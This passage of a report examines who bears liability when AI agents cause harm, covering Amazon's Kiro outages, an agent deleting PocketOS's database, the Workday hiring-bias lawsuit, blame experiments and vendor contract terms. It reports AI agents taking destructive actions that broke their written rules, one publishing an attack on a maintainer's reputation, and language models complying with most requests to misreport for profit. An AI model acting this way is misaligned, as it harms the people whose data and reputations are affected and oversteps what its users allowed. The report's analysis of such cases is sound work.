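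Amazon blamed user error rather than its AI agent, Kiro. People who worry about companies hiding behind their AI expect the opposite, but Amazon also sells Kiro, which GeekWire noted made stories of AI-caused outages particularly unwelcome. The "user" was Amazon's own engineer, so the blame stayed within the company. The excuse might have hurt Amazon in court, because it would normally be vicariously liable for its engineer's carelessness and had just announced that someone had set the permissions wrongly. It would have done better to argue that nobody could have predicted the agent's conduct, although a senior AWS employee had told the Financial Times that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon says that no customer asked about the interruption, so the admission did it little harm.

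The phrase "misconfigured access controls" would matter more if it were used against an outside customer. If PocketOS had been using Kiro, it would have meant that PocketOS should bear its own loss.

Gizmodo objected that a person could have made this mistake, but an AI agent did. The objection has some force, because the engineer's permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions might have tried something less drastic. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but this does not show that they are equally common. The OECD's entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), calls the agent's autonomous actions "central". However, the entry is labelled as AI-generated, and it describes the changes as unauthorised, whereas the newspaper's sources said that engineers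 had allowed them.

Amazon's account of a second incident changed. The company first told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, it then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In March the company corrected the newspaper again, about outages on Amazon's shopping site. It said that only one of them involved AI tools and that the cause was "unrelated to AI", but also that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, thought the company had moved from "informing" to "coping".

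### An anonymous operator and a theft

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected code that the agent submitted, and the post accused him of gatekeeping. The agent's operator had let it publish without review. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to write the post. This denial comes close to claiming that the AI acted on its own. Shambaugh would have had to identify the operator before he could sue.

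Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in late October 2026, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the hackers spent months preparing, including by using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The tool belonged to Binance, and the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that it was the only new element in the attack. The thieves are plainly at fault, but hijacking a tool is only worthwhile if it has access to something useful, and the thieves did not set up this tool.

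### How common blame-shifting is

We cannot tell from these incidents how often companies shift blame. People heard about them because a founder was angry enough to post, employees talked to a reporter, or the theft was enormous. If an agent deletes a customer's files and the vendor quietly pays, there may be no public statement to count. Public databases do not solve this problem. The OECD's monitor, for example, gathers incidents automatically from news reports, according to the AI Incident Database, so it will miss whatever journalists miss. A good estimate would require a sample of incidents chosen regardless of publicity, perhaps from insurance claims, and a record of what each company told its customers in private.

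The sample is also lopsided. PocketOS and SaaStr were running the agents that damaged their own data, so they had good reason to blame a supplier. The garden-centre chain's agent, by contrast, harms somebody else. PocketOS's rental customers were in much the same position as the pottery, but Crane addressed his post to founders, engineers and reporters rather than to them. The five cases do show that companies don't always blame the machine, since Masad and Amazon did not. They don't show whether the public believes any of these explanations, but researchers can test that by experiment.

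### What an agent is told and what it can do

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system was out of human control, the audit trails (records of its instructions and actions) later showed that it had done what it was told.

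In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan called this the clearest message yet from an administration official on liability for autonomous agents. The message came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and days before reports that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR. Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need to log who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied.

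Ferguson's remarks are not law, and he does not hold developers responsible for everything their products do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a provider was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient would use the product to break the law.

PocketOS is a difficult case for Ferguson's argument because nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Even Abdelwahab, who was defending Railway, agreed that nobody had. Crane relied on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. One rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Another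 forbade guessing, and the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. On the whole, Brinsa seems right that the agent broke its written instructions. He also points out that it never exceeded the access it had been given.

This distinction supports Ferguson's conclusion, but not his reason for it. If companies were responsible only for what they told an agent to do, a company could avoid responsibility by adding "never delete anything" to the prompt. A language model usually follows such an instruction, but a limit on access is enforced by other software. If a token can only read a database, any command to delete the database with that token will fail. Crane made a similar point when he criticized Cursor, calling system prompts (a vendor's standing instructions to a model) "advisory, not enforcing". But Crane himself had created the token and left it where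 the agent could find it.

Several parties can share responsibility for an agent's access. Crane created the token, Railway gave it more power than he realised, and Cursor's product let the agent use a credential from an unrelated file. Each could probably have prevented the loss with little effort. Railway's precaution looks especially easy, because its dashboard already had the 48-hour delay. However, American courts generally would not accept Railway's later repair as evidence that its earlier design was careless.

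Likewise, the garden-centre chain would have been safer building a cancellation limit into its ordering system than telling the agent to be careful.

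## Experiments on whether people blame the machine or the company

A company that blames its AI agent hopes that customers, and perhaps later a jury, will judge it less harshly. Psychologists and economists were studying similar questions before AI agents were common. Their experiments mostly ask participants to judge short invented stories, called vignettes. The stories usually vary whether a machine or a person made the mistake, but seldom vary what the company says afterwards. The results therefore show how people react to a machine's error, which may differ from how they react to a company that uses the error as an excuse.

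### Customers and job applicants

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, ran eight experiments on how consumers respond to a brand after a harmful error. Consumers reacted less negatively when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi propose that people think an algorithm is less able to intend and to act, so they hold it less responsible and are less angry with the brand. The last step is surprising, because one might expect customers who hold the algorithm less responsible to blame the company that chose to use it.

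Consumers were less forgiving if the algorithm had human features such as a name, used machine learning, did a task that called for subjective judgement, or interacted with customers. A customer-service agent called Ava that decides on refunds would meet all four conditions, so a company whose pricing formula fails can take more comfort from the findings than one whose chatbot fails. Srinivasan told Brooks, in *Sorry, Siri*, that companies with human-like algorithms should prepare for a worse reaction. Consumers were also less negative when the company used technology to supervise the algorithm, according to a summary by the American Marketing Association (2021). Srinivasan advised companies to publicise this kind of supervision, but perhaps not human supervision. A lawyer might prefer to publicise both, since either could be evidence of reasonable care.

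In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. More than 3,900 people in the United States, Canada and Norway took part, according to *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, apparently because they thought the algorithm had no prejudiced motive. Outrage rose if male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had written the algorithm. The team also found that people were less likely to hold the company legally liable for an algorithm's discrimination than for a person's. But companies got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

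The earlier studies attributed the lower outrage to perceived motive, but that explanation is less secure than the finding itself. In four later studies with 1,252 participants, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found that people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. This conference poster reported on perceived motive, not on outrage or liability.

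### Handing over a task

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) let people reward and punish each other with real money, because expressing an opinion costs nothing. Each of the 149 participants at a German university solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm with a similar error rate in the other. The person affected could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and had to set an amount for each possible outcome in advance.

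On average, participants rewarded choosers even for failure. In the machine group, choosers received €0.85 if they had failed by themselves and €1.30 if they had delegated to the algorithm and it had failed. In the human group, the figures were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid some punishment by delegating to a machine.

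The evidence for this is fairly thin. The difference in the machine group was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and the separate tests do not show that it was larger than the difference in the human group, which is the comparison that matters. Participants also gave about €0.32 more for delegating to the algorithm when it succeeded. That difference was not significant, but some participants may simply have approved of using the algorithm. People did not clearly take advantage of the leniency, but they had nothing to gain from a failure. 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, a difference that could also be due to chance.

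People behave differently when they can profit from a machine's misconduct. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants to report ten die rolls, with one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had a program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

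| How the participant instructed the program | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote an explicit rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague goal lets people benefit from cheating without having to ask for it explicitly.

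The 15% figure may not apply to today's AI agents, because people usually instruct them in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote instructions for a human and for a language model, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the model. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, although they earned more by obeying. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with about 60% to 95%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced compliance more than adding a general reminder about honesty. These models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

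These experiments had no punishment stage, so they show what people are willing to ask for but don't test whether they would get away with it. A company that gives its agent a vague goal may also leave more evidence than a manager who hints to an employee, as Köbis and colleagues acknowledge. This is because prompts are usually written down, while a hint may never be.

### Sharing control with a machine

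An AI agent often works alongside a person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied this arrangement using hypothetical car crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both drivers made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. On a 100-point scale combining blame and causal responsibility, they gave a machine main driver 57 if its backup was human and 68 if its backup was another machine, although the main driver had done the same thing in both cases.

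If this holds generally, a company could reduce the blame on its machine by putting a person next to it. But the effect got much smaller as the experiments became more realistic. Human drivers scored about 17 points higher than machines in the first two experiments, 11 points higher when participants read something like a newspaper article, and less than 3 points higher when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read such articles. Awad and colleagues expect juries to go too easy on car makers, but a gap of less than 3 points is weak support for that prediction.

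*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers. This may not conflict with the earlier study by Awad and colleagues, which put the person and the machine in the same car, whereas this one compared a car driving itself with a person driving a car. People may be hard on a machine that acts alone but excuse it when there is a person to blame, even if that person could do little. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants accepted that a driver had become less able to intervene, but still blamed mainly the driver. Other studies found that blame shifted towards the vehicle or its maker when the driver could not override the vehicle. An approval button might therefore protect an AI agent's reputation even if, as at the garden-centre chain, the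 manager has only a minute to check sixty changes.

### When the AI chooses the means

The cars in these stories had little choice about how to reach their goal, but the AI in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) had more. In the paper's basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty British and American participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45.

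A second experiment, with just over 50 people per version, varied how much the user had specified:

| What the user asked for | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | 50 | 74 |
| Neither (the AI chose the goal as well) | 49 | 73 |

The user was blamed much less when their instructions left out the hacking, but letting the AI choose the goal as well hardly reduced the blame further. The die-roll results showed that a vague goal makes it easier to ask for misconduct. Worryingly, it also seems to reduce the blame when misconduct follows.

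The user in these stories was an ordinary person. A further experiment added the AI's developer, which had either found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, or skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer's blame at about 78 when it had ignored the test results, and similarly when it had skipped the tests. Adding the developer reduced the blame on the user but barely changed the blame on the AI. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the AI heavily without blaming its developer any less. A company might therefore convince the public that its AI misbehaved and gain nothing. However, the developer was clearly at fault in both versions, and participants might have blamed a careful developer less.

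Blame also depended on how the story described the technology. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out, blame on the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. A company that describes its system as a long chain of components might benefit in the same way when it is sued, although participants in this experiment did not judge a company that ran the system.

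### Mock jurors who cannot blame the AI

In many American negligence trials, jurors must divide fault into percentages that add up to 100, and they cannot assign any to an AI system. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives the fault that people would otherwise assign to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and taught them a simplified legal test of fault. Each participant judged two of four cases, all involving a $100,000 loss.

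One case resembles the deletion at PocketOS. A shop owner and a restaurant owner share a server, which the shop owner manages. The shop owner has ignored two emails from the server company recommending backups and clear labels. The restaurant owner then gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full, assumes that old order data is no longer needed and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to the shop. The shop owner sues the restaurant owner and the company that makes the AI. Nguyen and colleagues call the maker the "deployer", although the restaurant owner put the agent to work.

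At first, participants could divide fault among the victim, the user, the maker and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case, as did 37% of responses to the deletion case. One participant made the autonomous-AI defence, which nobody had argued to them, by putting 65% of the fault on the AI and none on the maker, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

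Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system is not a legal person, and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. They illustrate the results with three people who had judged another case, about a leaked manuscript, in exactly the same way:

| | Victim | Maker | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First person, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
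| Second person, second round | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third person, second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first person gave the AI's share to its maker. The second raised everyone else's share in proportion. The third shifted fault to the victim and the user, leaving the maker with less than before. Most American states reduce a victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault, at least while that share is small. The victim would therefore receive $90,000 under the first person's figures and $75,000 under the third's. In the few states where any fault by the victim rules out compensation, the victim would get nothing under any of the three sets of figures.

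Nguyen and colleagues call this movement of fault "blame leakage". If the maker should absorb the AI's whole share, fault leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%). If people may instead scale up the other shares in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors favour the maker, because the higher one counts proportional scaling as a leak even though it favours no one. Even the lower figure may be too high, because every participant went through the same two rounds and some may simply have changed their minds. Each victim had also done something arguably careless, which gave jurors a reason, absent in the pottery case, to shift fault to them.

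The results suggest that blaming the AI may help its maker more than the business that runs it. In the deletion case, any fault that shifts to the "user" falls on the restaurant owner, whose position is much like the garden-centre chain's. The chain's lawyers could persuade a juror that the agent was at fault, but the juror could then move that fault back to the chain once the judge removed the agent from the list.

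Nguyen and colleagues propose protecting victims by making makers and users who were careless with generative AI jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the whole award from either of them, minus any deduction for the victim's own fault. This would help when fault shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

Such a rule might tempt jurors to find a little fault in a blameless company just to get the victim paid. To test this, participants in the experiment's final round saw how their fault percentages translated into money. Some learned rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change what the victim received. Only 10 of their 258 responses crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group, and none of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Pooling them gave a small shift of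 3.9 percentage points in the victim's favour. One participant raised the maker's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it could owe the full award, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the case. Participants were not told which defendant could afford to pay, whereas real jurors can usually guess that an AI company has more money than a restaurant owner.

### Why the results differ

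The results seem to conflict largely because the studies gave participants different tasks. Carro and Lagnado had them rate the AI and the developer on separate scales, so they could blame both heavily, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had them divide blame by percentage. Feier and colleagues measured how much money people gave or took away, which may not match either kind of rating. For example, a customer may feel less angry with a brand and still expect a full refund.

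Human-like presentation also matters, but the evidence is mixed. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that it made consumers less forgiving. Feier and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm no name, voice or face, which may have made leniency more likely. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between how much fault participants assigned to the AI and how far they saw their own everyday AI tools as having minds (correlations of about 0.1). But this was a measure of general attitude, and the researchers did not vary how human the AI in each case seemed.

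The effect of severity is harder to isolate because the technology, the participants and the questions varied across the studies along with the harm, which ranged from a few euros to a death. Nguyen and colleagues kept every loss at $100,000, so their results cannot show whether jurors would excuse an AI less readily for a larger loss.

### From vignettes to courts

Judges and tribunal members decided all the chatbot cases, from Air Canada's to the one in Hangzhou, without juries. They asked whether the chatbot's words were the company's, not how much blame the software deserved. Public leniency towards machines matters more in American jury trials, and in settlements, where each side has to guess what a jury would do.

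Even in a jury trial, the parties would dispute much of what a vignette presents as fact. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that the AI had chosen to hack the banks. A claimant's lawyer would dwell on who gave the AI access, what the tests had found and why nobody was monitoring it. Awad and colleagues note that people hear about real accidents with more emotional detail and alongside other people's opinions.

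Jurors also have to reach a verdict together, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants decided alone. About three-quarters of the participants' responses assigned the AI no fault, so a juror who wanted to assign it 65% would probably have to persuade several others who had assigned it none.

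## Workday's hiring software and the split between vendor and employer

Nguyen and colleagues' participants could divide fault between an AI system's maker and its user because the case included both. In a real dispute, the injured person first has to find someone to sue. This is hard for job applicants because they often don't know that an employer used AI to screen them. More than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys reported in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), but few applicants have sued.

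Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday instead of an employer. Workday sells personnel software to thousands of companies, and some of its tools score or sort job applications. These tools do less on their own than most AI agents, but they raise the same question of whether the vendor or its customer should be responsible for the results.

### Mobley's claims

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. One job had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. Another time he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m., which suggests nobody had read his application.

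Mobley relied mainly on three federal laws: the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race. These laws mostly regulate employers, because employers decide whom to hire. Mobley alleged both intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to.

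Workday replied that these laws did not apply to a software vendor. It said it sold only a "configurable software tool" and that Mobley had not shown that Workday controlled the tool's criteria, according to *Can AI Discriminate?*, an article by the law firm O'Hagan Meyer.

### How the vendor became an "employer"

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). At that stage she had to assume Mobley's allegations were true, so she decided only that Workday could be liable if he proved them.

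Lin started with the three laws' definitions of "employer", which all include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this wording only makes employers liable for what their legal agents do. Lin held that it also makes the legal agents themselves liable, and in her reasoning the legal agent is Workday, not its software.

Lin then considered which functions employers had handed over to Workday. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that a company is liable if it takes over a function that employers traditionally perform. In one of those cases, a pension administrator used mortality tables that gave men larger payments than women. Lin pointed out that under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations. Rejecting applicants is a traditional employer function, and Mobley alleged that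 employers had delegated it to Workday's tools. Workday's website supported his allegation, since it advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

Lin accepted that many software vendors are not legal agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has any part in the decision. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly used machine learning to decide whom to recommend and whom to reject.

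A general-purpose chatbot is hard to place between these examples. Suppose the garden-centre chain's personnel manager pastes fifty CVs into one and asks for the best five. The developer might count as the retailer's legal agent because its software takes part in the decision, but that seems doubtful when the developer never offered to screen applicants and does not know that its software has done so.

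Workday also relied on an earlier ruling in which the federal appeals court for the region refused to hold individual supervisors liable. That court reasoned that supervisors have limited resources and that employers already have good reason to control them. Lin thought neither reason applied to Workday, partly because Mobley had not alleged that Workday's customers tightly controlled its tools. This is a slightly odd use of agency law, because a principal's right to control someone is usually part of what makes that person an agent. An appeal court might question that reasoning, although Lin was interpreting anti-discrimination laws, which courts read broadly.

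### Who would be liable otherwise

Lin's last argument was about the consequences of ruling for Workday. She asked its lawyer to imagine a vendor that designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who don't know this. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor was not covered either, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin wrote that companies could then escape liability for hiring decisions by saying they had handed the job to "someone else (or here, artificial intelligence)".

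The example is persuasive but does not quite match the claims that survived. In the same order, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. Disparate impact requires no intent, so applicants could still sue an employer, which could be liable for a biased tool even if it did not know about the bias.

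Evidence is the larger problem. An employer that rejected Mobley once can argue, usually correctly, that a single rejection proves nothing. More than 100 rejections by companies in different industries that all used Workday are much more suggestive. A claim against the vendor lets an applicant present those rejections together.

Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. Mobley's claim under California law that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination failed for the time being, because he had not identified any employer that discriminated against him.

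### The collective action

By 2025 four more applicants over forty had joined Mobley. They asked to notify others in the same position, and Lin agreed in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The group covers people aged forty or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Their collective claim concerns only age discrimination, and people have to opt in to join.

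Workday objected that the group had no members, because its software did not recommend anyone. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that an applicant marked "low" could well have been denied a recommendation, even if a person at the employer made the final decision, so a vendor cannot avoid the claim simply by leaving that decision to its customer.

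The judge kept the spreadsheet exception, which excludes applicants from the group if the software only applied criteria that the employer alone had chosen. But she left open whether any bias came from Workday's algorithms or from employers' preferences, and the two may be hard to separate. Mobley alleges that another tool can observe which candidates an employer disfavours and then recommend fewer people like them. If he is right, Workday and the employer could each blame the other, Workday because it copied the employer's preferences and the employer because it followed the score.

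Workday also warned that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Preliminary certification only allows the notice to go out, and Workday can ask her to break up the group once both sides have gathered more evidence. By April 2026 the case had thousands of plaintiffs, according to *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026).

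### The position in late 2026

Lin has mostly ruled against Workday since then. On 6 March 2026 she held that the age discrimination law protects job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. In July she denied Workday's request for an immediate appeal because an appeal would not bring the case closer to an end (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). A later appeal could still raise the question of whether applicants have this protection, and the whole collective action depends on the answer.

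In June Lin also let claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead, including for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability as a legal agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Under California law, a company that takes part in hiring on an employer's behalf is directly liable for its own actions.

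Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but a magistrate judge ruled in May that it need not hand over its bias-testing data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). The plaintiffs will have to show any bias by other means.

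No court has decided whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. In its report for the quarter ending 31 July, Workday (2026) said it saw no reasonable possibility of a material loss from its legal disputes beyond what it had already set aside, though it did not name this case.

### A second defendant

Workday told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". If this is true, it helps Workday argue that employers never delegated anything. But the statement is awkward for those employers, who remain liable for their own hiring. Lin's reasoning starts from the rule that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating, and her orders do not relax that rule. The legal-agent theory adds the vendor as a defendant without releasing the employer.

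Mobley has not sued the employers, but other applicants could. An employer that blamed the software for rejecting an applicant would not escape liability, because delegating the decision makes the vendor liable too without excusing the employer.

The theory would not help the pottery in its dispute with the garden-centre chain. The chain delegated a traditional buyer's function to the vendor's software, but Lin relied on laws that define an employer to include its agents. Contract law has no similar definition of a buyer, and a vendor does not become a party to its customer's contracts by supplying the software that cancels them.

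### Moving the loss by contract

Once an injured person has won, the vendor and the deployer still have to split the cost, usually on terms they agreed in advance. State of AI reports that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability in March 2025, a finding it attributes to TermScout, a contract-analysis firm, and Stanford's CodeX centre.

A common cap is the amount the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's commercial terms use this cap, according to *Limitation of Liability Cap*, an entry by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. The cap can be much lower for beta (trial) services, where Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability to "the lesser of $1,000" and twelve months' fees. They also disclaim responsibility for the customer's "use of or reliance on" such services. A business that lets a trial version of an agent cancel orders therefore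 takes on nearly all the risk.

Other clauses assign responsibility for what happens in an account. A 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account". The clause does not mention AI agents, but an agent normally works through its customer's account. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* comes closer to mentioning them. The website host now counts third-party tools among the "Authorized Users" of its marketplace, and their actions are "bound to you as the customer". If a customer's agent bought the wrong service there, the customer would find it hard to argue that the agent had acted alone.

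Contracts can require either party to indemnify the other. Vendors that offer an indemnity often limit it to claims that their product infringes someone's intellectual property. Linear makes project management software, and its *Terms Update Summary June 2026* (2026) describes an indemnity of this kind. The standard liability cap does not apply to that indemnity, but it would not cover a loss such as a cancelled order. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* instead require shops that supply product listings to indemnify OpenAI, whose own liability "will not exceed $1,000".

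If an employer has given its vendor a broad indemnity, the employer might end up paying when applicants win against the vendor, and the vendor may pay very little. A court might refuse to enforce the indemnity, though, because it would let the vendor pass on the cost of its own discrimination.

### What an outsider can ignore

None of these clauses reduces what the injured person can claim. People can give up legal rights by agreement, but the pottery never agreed to the vendor's terms and received nothing in return for a cap. If it could be bound anyway, any two companies could abolish their liability to everyone else by signing a contract with each other. Job applicants likewise are not bound by Workday's contracts with employers, though they might be bound by terms they accepted when creating an account.

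Contract labels also have limited effect. OpenAI's business agreement states that OpenAI and its customer are "not legal partners or agents", as quoted by Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms. Such a clause would probably not have helped Workday, because Lin looked at the function the employers had delegated to it.

Suppose the retailer pays its vendor $60,000 a year for the purchasing agent. The pottery sues the retailer for breach of contract and wins its full $400,000. The retailer then turns to the vendor and blames the approval screen. What it recovers depends on the vendor's promise:

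| Vendor's promise to cover claims by suppliers | Vendor bears | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400,000 |
| Indemnity capped at one year's fees | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| Indemnity without a cap | $400,000 | $0 |

The retailer owes the pottery $400,000 in every row. If the retailer also spent $50,000 on lawyers, the capped indemnity would still pay only $60,000, and the retailer's share would rise to $390,000. If the vendor went bankrupt, the retailer might recover nothing and would still owe the pottery the full $400,000. If the retailer went bankrupt instead, the pottery generally could not claim the $60,000 directly from the vendor.

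A customer that suffers the loss itself is worse off than the pottery because it agreed to the supplier's terms. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's commercial terms cap total liability and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits and lost data. Under terms like these, a firm whose agent deleted its database, as PocketOS's did, might recover no more than a year's fees even if it had a good case that the supplier was careless.

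## Automated-car crashes and the blame placed on the human supervisor

Companies can shift losses to one another by contract, but they can also shift blame to a person, usually whoever was assigned to watch the machine. Two fatal car crashes show in unusual detail how this works.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her as a safety driver, to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds:

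| Time before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but takes her for a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a crash is imminent and holds back the brakes for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
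| 0.2 seconds | Does not brake hard, because it can no longer avoid the crash | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Travelling at about 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although its safety drivers encountered such people and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The one-second delay was meant to prevent needless braking at false alarms, and Uber relied on the safety driver to respond to real hazards. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory emergency braking avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and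 slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing cause. Uber had no safety division. Five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, and although supervisors rarely watched the footage, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that others were doing the same. CollisionWeek reported that the NTSB's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation.

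### One prosecution

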